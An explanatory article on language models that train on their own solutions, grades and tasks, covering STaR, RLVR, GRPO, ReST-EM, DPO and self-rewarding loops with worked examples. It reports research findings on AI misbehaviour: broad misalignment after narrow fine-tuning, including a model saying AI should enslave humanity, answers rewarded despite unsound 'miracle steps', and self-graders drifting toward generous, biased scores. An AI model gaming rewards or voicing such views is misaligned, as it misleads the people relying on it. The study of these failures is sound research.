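# Language models that generate their own training data and tasks

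## The parts of a self-training loop

A language model is a computer program that learns to continue text by training on text that people wrote. Since about 2022, researchers have also trained these models on material the models generated: worked solutions, grades for answers, study notes, and eventually the problems as well. A self-training loop repeats this process. In each round, the model produces material, a procedure selects or scores it, and training on the result changes the model, which then starts the next round. The main question is which parts of its training a model can supply itself.

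### Ordinary training, with one example

A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many remain? The answer is 46. Everything below uses this problem as its example.

A model's response to the problem depends on its weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) it uses to turn the text so far into a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Training means adjusting those numbers. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text and adjust the weights to make the words that actually came next more probable. The result, called a base model, has learned a good deal of arithmetic, but it only continues text. Given the baker problem, it may well write a second problem about a butcher, because on many worksheets one problem follows another.

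Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) carries on from there with a much smaller set of demonstrations. Somebody writes out a good response: 12 times 8 is 96, 96 minus 50 is 46, so 46 rolls remain. The steps before the answer are a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Training then makes the whole response more probable after that question. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, write the quantity that training pushes down as

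$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(c^{\star}, y^{\star} \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $c^{\star}$ the demonstrated trace, $y^{\star}$ the answer, and $\pi_\theta$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that text. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over all the demonstrations. If the model gives the baker demonstration a probability of 0.2, the loss is −log 0.2, about 1.6; at a probability of 0.5 it is about 0.7. (Real probabilities for a whole paragraph are far smaller, but the direction is the same.)

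Reinforcement learning doesn't require demonstrations. The model makes attempts, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check. Someone still has to supply the correct answer, 46, but the model produces its own trace, and a few lines of code compare its final number with that answer. Some groups apply RLVR directly to a base model, without first training it on demonstrations. Researchers call this the "zero" setting, which the name Absolute Zero alludes to.

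In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for the update, how much the model learns depends heavily on the choice of problem. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), gives the formula. The model makes a group of attempts at the same question, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose the model tries the baker problem eight times and gets the correct answer, 46, three times. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct attempt scores about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The update makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to their scores. If all eight attempts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every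 reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Which problems are useful therefore changes as the model improves.

The check also misses some errors because it covers only the final number. A trace with two mistakes that cancel out earns the same reward as a sound one.

### Five parts

A self-training loop has five parts, and the baker problem already contains all of them.

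- **Tasks** are the questions or texts the model works on.
- **Solutions** are what the model writes in response, here the eight attempts.
- The **verifier** is whatever decides if an attempt is right. Here it is a comparison with 46; elsewhere it may be a program that runs code, a proof checker or another language model.
- **Selection** turns the verdicts into training material. The simplest rule keeps the three correct attempts and throws away the other five, while GRPO keeps all eight and weights them.
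- The **weight update** is the training step itself, including settings such as how far to move the weights each time.

By this account, ordinary RLVR is already a modest self-training loop, since the model writes the solutions. The four best-known methods differ in what else they leave to the model. In *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), people supplied the questions, the correct answers and about ten worked examples, and the model wrote the rest of the reasoning. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) also had the model grade its own answers, although in the main experiments a separate, fixed model wrote the new prompts. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (SEAL; Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) had the model write the text it then trained on and, in some experiments, choose settings for the weight update, while the source passages and test questions came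 from outside. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues), the model wrote both the tasks and the solutions, and a program that runs Python code checked them.

These four cannot be ranked in a single order, because SEAL gives the model some say over the update but not over the tasks, while Absolute Zero lets it set the tasks but not the update. The survey by Yang and colleagues does define levels, but bases them on two separate questions: where the feedback comes from, and who determines the tasks and environments. At the lowest level, L0, a person supplies an answer or judgement for every training example. The highest, L4, is an idealised loop in which feedback, tasks and model develop together, and people only state intentions, set safety limits and check independently. Some methods are still hard to place. The survey puts self-rewarding models on the border between feedback that rests on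 human criteria and feedback that does not, because the model assigns the grades but often still relies on prompts and grading formats written by people.

### Weights and files

Some related systems have every part of these loops except the last, which is training the model. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is an agent that plays Minecraft using OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 proposes each task and writes a program to carry it out. A second instance of GPT-4 judges whether the program worked, and the agent saves programs that pass in a library for later use. A model therefore supplies the tasks, solutions, verifier and selection, but GPT-4's weights don't change. The agent stores what it learns as readable code, which other agents can use unmodified. AutoGPT, another agent, failed all 12 of its attempts at four unfamiliar tasks without Voyager's library and completed 4 of 12 with it.

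Storing lessons this way is now common. *EvoSkill* (2026) describes a format, used in several agent products, in which a skill is a folder containing a file of instructions and sometimes scripts. Some systems both store lessons and train on them. *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps an agent's experience in an external store and trains a small add-on set of weights on part of it. It deletes the stored records only if the updated model performs well enough without them, compared with the original model with them.

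The difference matters because a file of instructions does nothing until the agent opens it, whereas a changed weight can affect any later computation, including on inputs unrelated to the training. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found disturbing behaviour well outside coding. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, including the opinion that AI should enslave humanity, while the original model gave none. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, even with very small weight changes, and treats its cause as an open question. The models had not generated the insecure code themselves in a loop, so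 this is evidence about weight updates in general. In SEAL, a milder case from research on self-training, Zweiger and colleagues updated a model on one passage after another, each time with notes the model had written, and its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell.

Once a model has learned something wrong, it is hard to remove from the weights. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, point out that correcting even one fact, such as the name of a head of state, takes retraining or special editing that may disturb other abilities, and that auditing is hard because the knowledge is spread over billions of weights. A developer can go back to a saved copy of the old weights, but that discards everything the model has learned since. Researchers have had mixed success with unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge while keeping the rest. *Does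 Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) explains that this training may only change how a model retrieves a fact, so that a reworded question brings it back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) adds that further fine-tuning on harmless data, with no overlap with the removed material, can also restore it. This is a problem for a self-training loop, because the next round fine-tunes the model again.

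### Reasons for handing work to the model

The usual reason given for self-training despite these drawbacks is a shortage of both text and problems with known answers. Zweiger and colleagues cite a projection by Villalobos and colleagues that by 2028 developers will have trained the leading models on all the public text people have written, and they conclude that further progress will depend on models generating useful training material of their own. RLVR uses problems with known answers, which take expertise to write, and Zhao and colleagues argue that the effort of building large, good collections of them may soon become unsustainable. Easing one shortage doesn't necessarily ease the other. For example, a model's notes on an existing passage provide more text to train on, but they don't supply new, checkable problems.

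Even a large collection of tasks has a fixed difficulty. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* that tasks too hard for the model make training unstable, and tasks it has outgrown stop producing gains. The second problem is the eight-out-of-eight case from the baker example, across a whole dataset. A source of tasks that adjusts to the model would avoid both problems, and the model itself is an obvious candidate for that source.

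The more ambitious reason is to get beyond human skill. Yuan and colleagues assume that superhuman agents will need superhuman feedback, and that a reward system trained on human preferences may stop at the human level. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if AI ever surpasses human intelligence, it may have little left to learn from problems set by people. Both claims are conjectures, and the experiments in both papers deal with much more ordinary things, such as following instructions and short coding exercises. The argument also leaves open what would establish that an answer is right if no person can set the problem or judge the answer.

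Board games show that this can work. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that started with random weights and no human games. It played against itself, running 800 search simulations before each move. The rules gave each finished game a score of −1, 0 or +1, and training adjusted the network's weights to better predict both the result and the moves selected by the search. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion program, after four hours of training, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. Once fully trained, it lost none of 100 games against Stockfish. Zhao and colleagues compare their approach to AlphaZero because both learn from self-play without human examples of the task.

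AlphaZero had a reliable verifier, which a language model that invents its own problems lacks. Silver and colleagues report that they gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to work out the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score it. Even a chess game between two copies of a beginner therefore has a correct result. When a language model makes up a baker problem and then answers it, the text provides no way to check the answer, and the same misconception may have shaped both. Self-play in chess also keeps the difficulty matched to the player, because the opponent improves exactly as fast, while a model that invents problems can start producing trivial or nonsensical ones.

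AlphaZero also started from nothing, whereas a language model enters its loop with what it learned from human writing in pretraining. AlphaZero's generality was limited. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the same method learned three games, but that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Researchers who train language models on coding tasks the models make themselves hope for broader generality, where practice in one subject improves the model in another.

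A self-training loop needs a way to check the model's answers. Zhao and colleagues used only Python programs, where running the program gives the answer. Three years earlier, STaR used a simpler method, relying on questions whose answers people had already written down.

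## Training on one's own correct solutions

In 2022, developers who wanted a language model to write out its reasoning usually either fine-tuned it on thousands of worked solutions written by people or used few-shot prompting, which means putting a handful of worked examples in the prompt for the model to imitate. Few-shot prompting required far fewer written solutions, but it generally performed worse than fine-tuning a model on a large set of answers without reasoning. STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, used few-shot prompting to generate the worked solutions for fine-tuning.

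### One round on ten problems

Suppose there are ten school problems, including the baker problem, each with its answer on file. For each one, the model gets a prompt with the worked examples followed by the problem, and writes a rationale (the STaR paper's word for a reasoning trace) and an answer. It makes one attempt per problem, choosing the most probable continuation at every step. If four of the ten answers match the ones on file, STaR keeps those four traces and discards the other six.

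If the round stopped there, the loop would soon stall, because the model would learn nothing from the problems it failed. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added a step they called rationalization. For each failed problem, the prompt includes the correct answer, and the model writes a trace that leads to it. On the baker problem, the model might first have added 12 and 8, subtracted the result from 50 and answered 30. With 46 in the prompt, it can more easily find 12 times 8 minus 50. Suppose five of the six new traces reach the given answer. Those five join the training set without the hint, as if the model had solved the problems unaided.

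The set now has nine examples, and STaR fine-tunes the original model on them. The new model attempts all ten problems again, perhaps getting six right this time, and its traces form the next training set. Each round starts from the original weights to limit overfitting, so only the text carries over between rounds. The loop ends when accuracy stops rising.

Nobody reads the nine traces. In one, the model might have calculated the cost of 2 notebooks at 2 dollars each by adding the number of notebooks to the price. The trace goes into the training set because the answer, 4 dollars, is right, even though the same method would give 5 dollars instead of 6 for 3 notebooks. One of the rationalized traces may just restate the problem and then give the answer from the prompt. If both happen, all nine traces pass the filter but only seven are sound.

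### Why filtering approximates a policy gradient

STaR looks like ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but it is close to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The quantity to maximise is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{(\hat r,\, \hat y) \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat y = y_i)\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is a problem, $y_i$ is its reference answer, and $\hat r$ and $\hat y$ are the reasoning trace and answer that a model with weights $\theta$ produces. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. $J$ is the expected number of problems the model gets right with one sampled attempt at each.

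To increase $J$, we need its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest. The average inside $J$ is a sum over all possible texts of probability times reward, and only the probabilities depend on the weights. Since the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, the gradient is again an average over the model's own attempts:

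$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{(\hat r,\, \hat y) \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat y = y_i)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\hat r, \hat y \mid x_i)\right]$$

This is a policy gradient, the basic tool of reinforcement learning for language models. The zeros remove every failed attempt, and what remains makes the successful ones more probable. Fine-tuning on the filtered set $D$ does much the same, by reducing

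$$L_{\text{STaR}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\, \hat r,\, y) \in D} \log p_\theta(\hat r, y \mid x)$$

STaR matches the formula only approximately. It uses the model's single most probable attempt instead of random ones, which reduces noise but narrows the range of reasoning. It also makes many updates on one batch of traces, while the formula requires fresh attempts after every update. Rationalized traces fit the formula least well, because the model generates them with the answer in its prompt.

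For a single problem, fine-tuning on a model's own correct solutions can push the model in exactly the same direction as the policy gradient. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a 0/1 reward, the policy gradient points the same way as fine-tuning on samples from an ideal teacher, which is the current model with its correct solutions made more probable by a fixed factor. Keeping only the correct solutions is the limiting case. Across several problems, the two methods weight the problems differently. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the policy gradient gives correct solutions to the easier problem nine times as much total weight, while a filtered set with one correct solution per problem weights them equally.

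### The original experiments

Zelikman and colleagues first trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, to add two numbers of up to five digits, using traces that work through the digits and carries. With worked examples in the prompt but no training, GPT-J got less than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round of training with rationalization raised that to 32%. After 16 rounds, STaR reached 89.5% across all lengths, compared with 76.3% for a GPT-J fine-tuned on 10,000 sums without traces. Without rationalization, the model did poorly on each length until it had mastered the one before. When the experimenters later added longer sums to the training, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, lengths it had never trained on.

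The other two tasks used existing question sets. CommonsenseQA has 9,741 training questions about everyday life, each with five answer choices, and GSM8K has 7,473 school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve.

| GPT-J setup | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, answer only | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Few-shot, with reasoning | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
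| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J trained with STaR nearly matched a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger and scored 73.0%, while people score 89%. Rationalization made little difference on GSM8K. It contributed traces for only 0.5% of the training problems, so even with the answer in the prompt, GPT-J could seldom produce reasoning that led to it.

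STaR's scores with GPT-J are now out of date. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen-3-4B, a smaller model than GPT-J, answered 85% of GSM8K problems correctly before any STaR training.

### From STaR to large-scale reinforcement learning

STaR is based on expert iteration, an older method in which a slow "expert", such as a search through possible moves, finds better decisions than a network makes alone. The network trains to imitate the expert, and the improved network then makes the search stronger. AlphaZero's training follows this pattern. STaR uses an answer check in place of the expert, and this check doesn't improve from round to round.

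A simpler relative is rejection sampling, which draws many attempts and keeps those that pass a check. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, built a loop on it called ReST-EM and applied it to Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. The letters EM stand for expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between two steps. In the first, the model's distribution over solutions is reweighted by the reward,

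$$q(y \mid x) \propto r(x, y)\, p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)$$

which for a 0/1 reward means that only its correct solutions remain. The second step fits the model to $q$. In practice, PaLM 2 wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition maths problems, a program discarded the wrong ones, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on the rest. They kept at most ten solutions per problem, because easy problems would otherwise have dominated the set.

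Accuracy on new maths problems rose by about 6 percentage points for both a smaller and a larger PaLM 2 model. Three rounds gave slightly higher accuracy than a single round with three times as many samples (41.9% against 40.3%). On a smaller collection of 2,342 coding problems, most of the gain came in the first round. The second round made results worse even though accuracy on the training problems kept rising, and Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting.

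Fine-tuning on the model's own solutions also worked better than fine-tuning on solutions people had written, even with the same 5,000 or so questions and only one solution per question. The paper's explanation is that a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it would write itself.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards removed the separate rounds. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes its own version as closely related to STaR, but "entirely online", so the model trains on fresh attempts throughout. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places STaR among the earliest efforts that led to today's reasoning models. Unlike STaR, GRPO, the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, also makes failed attempts less probable. This difference may matter less than it seems, since *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that training only on correct attempts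 performed nearly as well as GRPO, and that GRPO's main advantage came from skipping problems on which every attempt had failed.

Another extension is to train on the whole search for a solution, including the dead ends. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* because textbook solutions leave out the false starts that came before them. The search runs until it finds a solution that passes a check. In their test of a related idea, a model that learned to revise its earlier attempts improved by only 2% over the starting model.

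All these methods need problems and a way to check the answers. Singh and colleagues list both as limitations, because people must collect a set of problems for each new task and design or train a reward for it. However, 1,000 maths questions were enough for a significant gain. Absolute Zero later had the model write the problems as well as the solutions.

### What the filter lets through

STaR needs a starting model that already produces enough correct traces to learn from. GPT-2, which is older and smaller than GPT-J, produced too few to improve even on addition. *RL-STaR* (2024) finds a similar condition in a simplified mathematical model, where the starting model has to capture enough of the correct reasoning steps to beat a random one. RLVR has the same difficulty. According to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewards are especially scarce when a model has had no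 exposure to a subject or style of reasoning.

A trace with flawed reasoning can also pass the filter if the model guesses the right answer. CommonsenseQA questions have five choices, so a random guess is right 20% of the time. One question described a small dog barking up at a squirrel that had run home. In a trace that passed the filter, the model noted that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer was a tree. Zelikman and colleagues warned that the problem would be worse for questions with two choices.

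Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, later tried such a task, where a model had to pick which of two responses another AI model had rated higher. Filtered fine-tuning barely changed accuracy, which went from 67.75% to 67.4%. Accuracy reached 73.9% when they also used the failed traces, training the model to prefer successful traces to failed ones. This fits the warning about guessing, but the second method also used a different training objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

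Harder questions reduce lucky guesses, but models can still reach correct answers through unsound reasoning. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined a 4-billion-weight model trained on maths with a reward only for the final answer. Among its correct answers, they found 34 cases where it had skipped a necessary check, such as ruling out zero before dividing, and 21 "miracle steps", where it jumped from a confused derivation to the right result. When the model answered without reasoning, its 64 most likely guesses included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of flaw. Mang and colleagues think the model had partly memorised these answers in pretraining. Rewarding the final answer then reinforces recalling an answer instead of deriving it.

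They had some success with a remedy in which a grading model scored each trace against a marking scheme for that problem. Miracle steps fell by 71%. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the share of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition that received at least one sound solution rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The remedy requires a marking scheme for every problem, which is much more to supply than a numerical answer.

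Rationalization is especially prone to this kind of error because the answer is already in the prompt. When Zelikman and colleagues included hints in some training examples, the model learned that the hinted answer was always right. When asked where a man with a coffee was waiting for his wife to arrive from France, it argued for the airport but then gave the hinted answer, "train station". Singh and colleagues dropped rationalization after early experiments in which it produced many more correct answers with faulty reasoning. They sampled many varied attempts instead, which Zelikman and colleagues had found harmful with GPT-J for the same reason. Singh and colleagues used PaLM 2, a far stronger model, which may explain the difference, but neither group tested this.

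Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) revived the idea in another form in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*. One copy of a model attempts a problem, while a second copy has the reference solution in its prompt. At each point in the attempt, the second copy gives its probabilities for the next token without writing any text itself, and training moves the first copy's probabilities towards them. The researchers report that this method matches GRPO while generating far less text.

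Later tests cast doubt on whether the reference solution causes the gain. When Adhinarta and colleagues removed it from the second copy's prompt, that copy's probabilities hardly changed. Most of the gain came from running the second copy, but not the first, in a mode that writes long reasoning before answering. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) also describes this effect, calling it "reasoning arbitrage". Adhinarta and colleagues also tested a related method that shows the second copy one of the model's own successful programs. On unfamiliar coding problems, it lowered the accuracy of all three models they tried by 0.5 to 9.9 points, while GRPO raised it by 2.6 to 4.9. So far there is little sign that models learn much about reasoning from being shown the solution in this way.

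### The cost to calibration

A model trained only on its correct solutions gets no examples of its own mistakes, which Yeom and colleagues argue makes it overconfident. To measure confidence, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". If a model is 90% confident in each of ten answers and six are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3. Expected calibration error averages these gaps over all levels of confidence, so zero is ideal.

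STaR worsened calibration most clearly in Qwen-3-4B. Three rounds on competition maths raised the model's accuracy from 40.7% to 43.2% but nearly tripled its calibration error, from 0.093 to 0.273. The other five models give weaker support to the paper's general claim that STaR consistently worsens calibration, since the error rose slightly in two of them and fell slightly in three. On GSM8K, which the models had not trained on, STaR reduced Qwen-3-4B's calibration error from 0.364 to 0.099.

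Their remedy, EpiCaR, also makes use of the failed attempts. The model still learns to write only the correct solutions, but it also trains to judge whether each attempt is right, with "yes" as the answer for successes and "no" for failures. On competition maths, this cut the calibration error of Llama-3-3B from 0.376 to 0.108 and raised accuracy by a point. Qwen-3-4B's error fell to 0.137, half its error under STaR but still higher than before training. The two smallest models became worse calibrated than before any training. Yeom and colleagues attribute this to the models having too few correct solutions or too little capacity to learn to tell correct attempts from incorrect ones.

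Better confidence estimates also save computation. When an 8-billion-parameter model trained with EpiCaR answered each problem 10 times and weighted its votes by confidence, it did as well as a STaR-trained model using 30 attempts and unweighted votes. EpiCaR takes its "yes" and "no" labels from the same known answers that STaR uses to filter solutions, so it has been shown to work only on maths and code, where a program can check the result.

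## Models that grade their own answers

Unlike maths and coding problems, most requests to a language model have no single correct answer to check against. For example, there are many good replies to "How should I store a fresh loaf so that it keeps for several days?" Developers usually train for such requests with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Yuan and colleagues worried that human preferences would limit how good such a reward model could get, and that it stays frozen while the language model improves. A self-rewarding model uses the same weights to answer and to grade, so training on one task might improve the other.

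### From human examples to preference pairs

Yuan and colleagues started the loop by fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, a base model from Meta, on 3,200 instructions and responses that people had written for Open Assistant, a public dataset. They added 1,630 examples of grading. Open Assistant includes human rankings of several responses to the same prompt, but no scores or reasons, so a model trained on the 3,200 examples wrote the scores and reasons. The researchers kept only the gradings that put the responses in the same order as people had. STaR uses the same kind of filter, but checks against correct answers instead of human rankings.

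The resulting model, M1, begins the first round of self-training with new prompts, which a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote in advance to save time. (In a small test, the self-rewarding models could also write new prompts, though the later models tended to go on and answer them.) M1 writes four answers to each prompt and grades every answer three times.

The grading prompt awards up to five points, one each for relevance, covering a substantial part of the question, usefulness, a clear and well-organised reply in the style of an AI assistant, and expert quality with nothing superfluous. The model writes a short justification and then the total. People supplied this prompt, and its wording strongly affects how often the model agrees with human rankings. Before any training on grading, the model ranked pairs of responses the same way people had 65.1% of the time with this additive prompt,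 but only 26.6% of the time with another five-point prompt that described each score as a separate category.

Suppose M1 gives these scores to four answers about the loaf:

| Answer | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A: brief; wrap it, keep it at room temperature, freeze the leftovers, avoid the fridge | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 |
| B: long and neatly organised; wrap it and keep it in the fridge | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 |
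| C: one line recommending a bread bin | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 |
| D: a history of sourdough with a passing remark on storage | 1, 1, 2 | 1.33 |

The highest and lowest scorers, B and D, become a preference pair, and A and C are discarded. If all four averages were equal, the prompt would yield no pair. B scored highest even though its main advice is wrong, since bread goes stale faster in a fridge. None of the five points is explicitly awarded for correctness.

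### Direct preference optimization

The model trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a simpler alternative to RLHF. It minimises

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

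Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before the update. Each fraction measures how much more or less probable an answer has become. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all pairs. The constant $\beta$, which Yuan and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how far the model has to move from the frozen copy to satisfy a preference.

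At the start, the two copies are identical, so both logarithms are 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then makes answer B about 7.4 times as probable as before (a logarithm of 2) and answer D about one-twentieth as probable (a logarithm of −3). The difference is 5, and multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, the loss falls to 0.47.

The formula comes from the usual aim of RLHF, which is to maximise reward while staying close to the original model. For a reward $r$, the ideal model for that trade-off has the form

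$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^{*}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Under a standard model of choice, the probability of preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$. Both answers share a prompt, so that term cancels, and what remains is the expression inside the loss. A developer can therefore fit the preferences without training a reward model.

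DPO uses only the order of the two answers, so a pair scoring 4.67 and 1.33 has the same loss as one scoring 4.0 and 3.67. The losing answers still matter. When Yuan and colleagues instead fine-tuned on 11,254 answers with perfect scores, without any losing answers, the model was no better than the one trained only on human-written responses.

### Three rounds with Llama 2

M1 produced 3,964 pairs, which trained M2, and M2 produced 6,942 pairs, which trained M3. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, M2 beat M1 on 55.5% of 256 test prompts, lost on 11.7%, and tied on the rest. M3 beat M2 on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. The baseline in the table below is the model trained only on the 3,200 human-written responses.

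| | Baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | – | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with people on pairs | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (characters) | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Maths, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.93 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| Other subjects (out of 10) | 8.60 | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 50.7% | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

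Newer models have long since replaced Llama 2 and these versions of GPT-4, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Still, the experiment was an early sign that a model could improve over more than one round by grading its own answers. The model also got better at grading without any new examples of grading, which Yuan and colleagues attributed to it following instructions better in general.

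However, most of the improvement in grading came from the human rankings, which raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-training added three more points. Without the 1,630 grading examples, the model gave nearly every answer a 4. This left only 541 usable pairs for the first round and made the later gains much smaller.

Gains were also small in maths, code and reasoning, where correctness matters most. Scores rose by about a third of a point between M1 and M3, and accuracy on GSM8K fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the Open Assistant prompts contained too few reasoning tasks. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also notes the weakness in maths and has the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole.

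Answers more than doubled in length, which makes the win rates harder to interpret because model evaluators tend to favour long answers. The researchers also preferred the later models' answers in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, so the gains are less likely to reflect only GPT-4's preferences, although people may favour longer answers too.

### Judging the judgments

In Yuan and colleagues' loop, all the new training pairs are answers, so the model isn't trained directly to grade. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) argues that this is why such loops soon stop improving, since a grader that doesn't get better eventually either can't tell better answers from worse ones or rewards the wrong things. The paper therefore gives the same model a third role, the meta-judge, which compares two gradings of one answer and picks the more accurate one.

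The experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a smaller and newer model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The researchers first fine-tuned it on the human-ranked grading examples. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and graded every answer 11 times. For each prompt, the meta-judge compared pairs of gradings of the answer whose scores varied most. It compared each pair in both orders because the first grading shown might have an advantage. The researchers used the results to calculate an Elo score for each grading, as is done for chess players. The best and worst gradings formed another preference pair, and the researchers then used DPO to train the model on both kinds of pair.

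They also changed how the loop chose answers, picking the shortest answer with a score near the top as the winner and the longest with a score near the bottom as the loser. This kept the average length at around 2,000 characters over four rounds.

On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges answers to 805 everyday prompts, the model's length-corrected win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding with the same length control but no meta-judge reached 35.5%. On harder prompts, the scores were 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, a difference within the margin of error.

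It is less clear that the model became a better judge. On 170 pairs of answers, it agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time after four rounds, compared with 53.0% without the meta-judge. Guessing would give 50%. In a second test, each model picked the best and worst of seven answers, and GPT-4 then compared the two. Agreement was about 64% with or without the meta-judge. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain didn't last through the later rounds.

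The meta-judge also became more biased. It preferred the grading with the higher score in 63% of comparisons before training and in 98% after one round. When two gradings gave the same score, its preference for the first one shown rose from 48% to 88%. Training on these choices taught the model to grade generously, and the average score rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. After the second round, the researchers stopped training the model's grading and trained only its answers. Because the meta-judge was the same model, it had added no independent information.

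### Errors shared by writer and grader

Even a poor grader can be useful if its mistakes are random. Suppose it picks the better answer in 64 of 100 pairs. If the 36 mistakes have nothing in common, they push the model in different directions and largely cancel out, while the 64 correct choices add up. But if most of the mistakes favour the same thing, such as length or a particular false belief, they add up too. Averaging three or even 11 gradings doesn't remove these shared mistakes, because every grading comes from the same weights.

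The fridge advice is a mistake of the second kind. A model that has wrongly learned that bread keeps best in the fridge will often give that advice and tend to score it highly. DPO then makes the advice more probable, and the updated model may score it even higher in the next round. Answer A was correct, but it never entered the training data because its score was in the middle. According to the survey by Yang and colleagues, feedback is more prone to such correlated errors when it rests less on independent evidence, and a model and its evaluator may adapt to each other while performance on outside measures stalls or falls. The same problem arises when a loop uses agreement among a model's own answers as a sign that they are correct.

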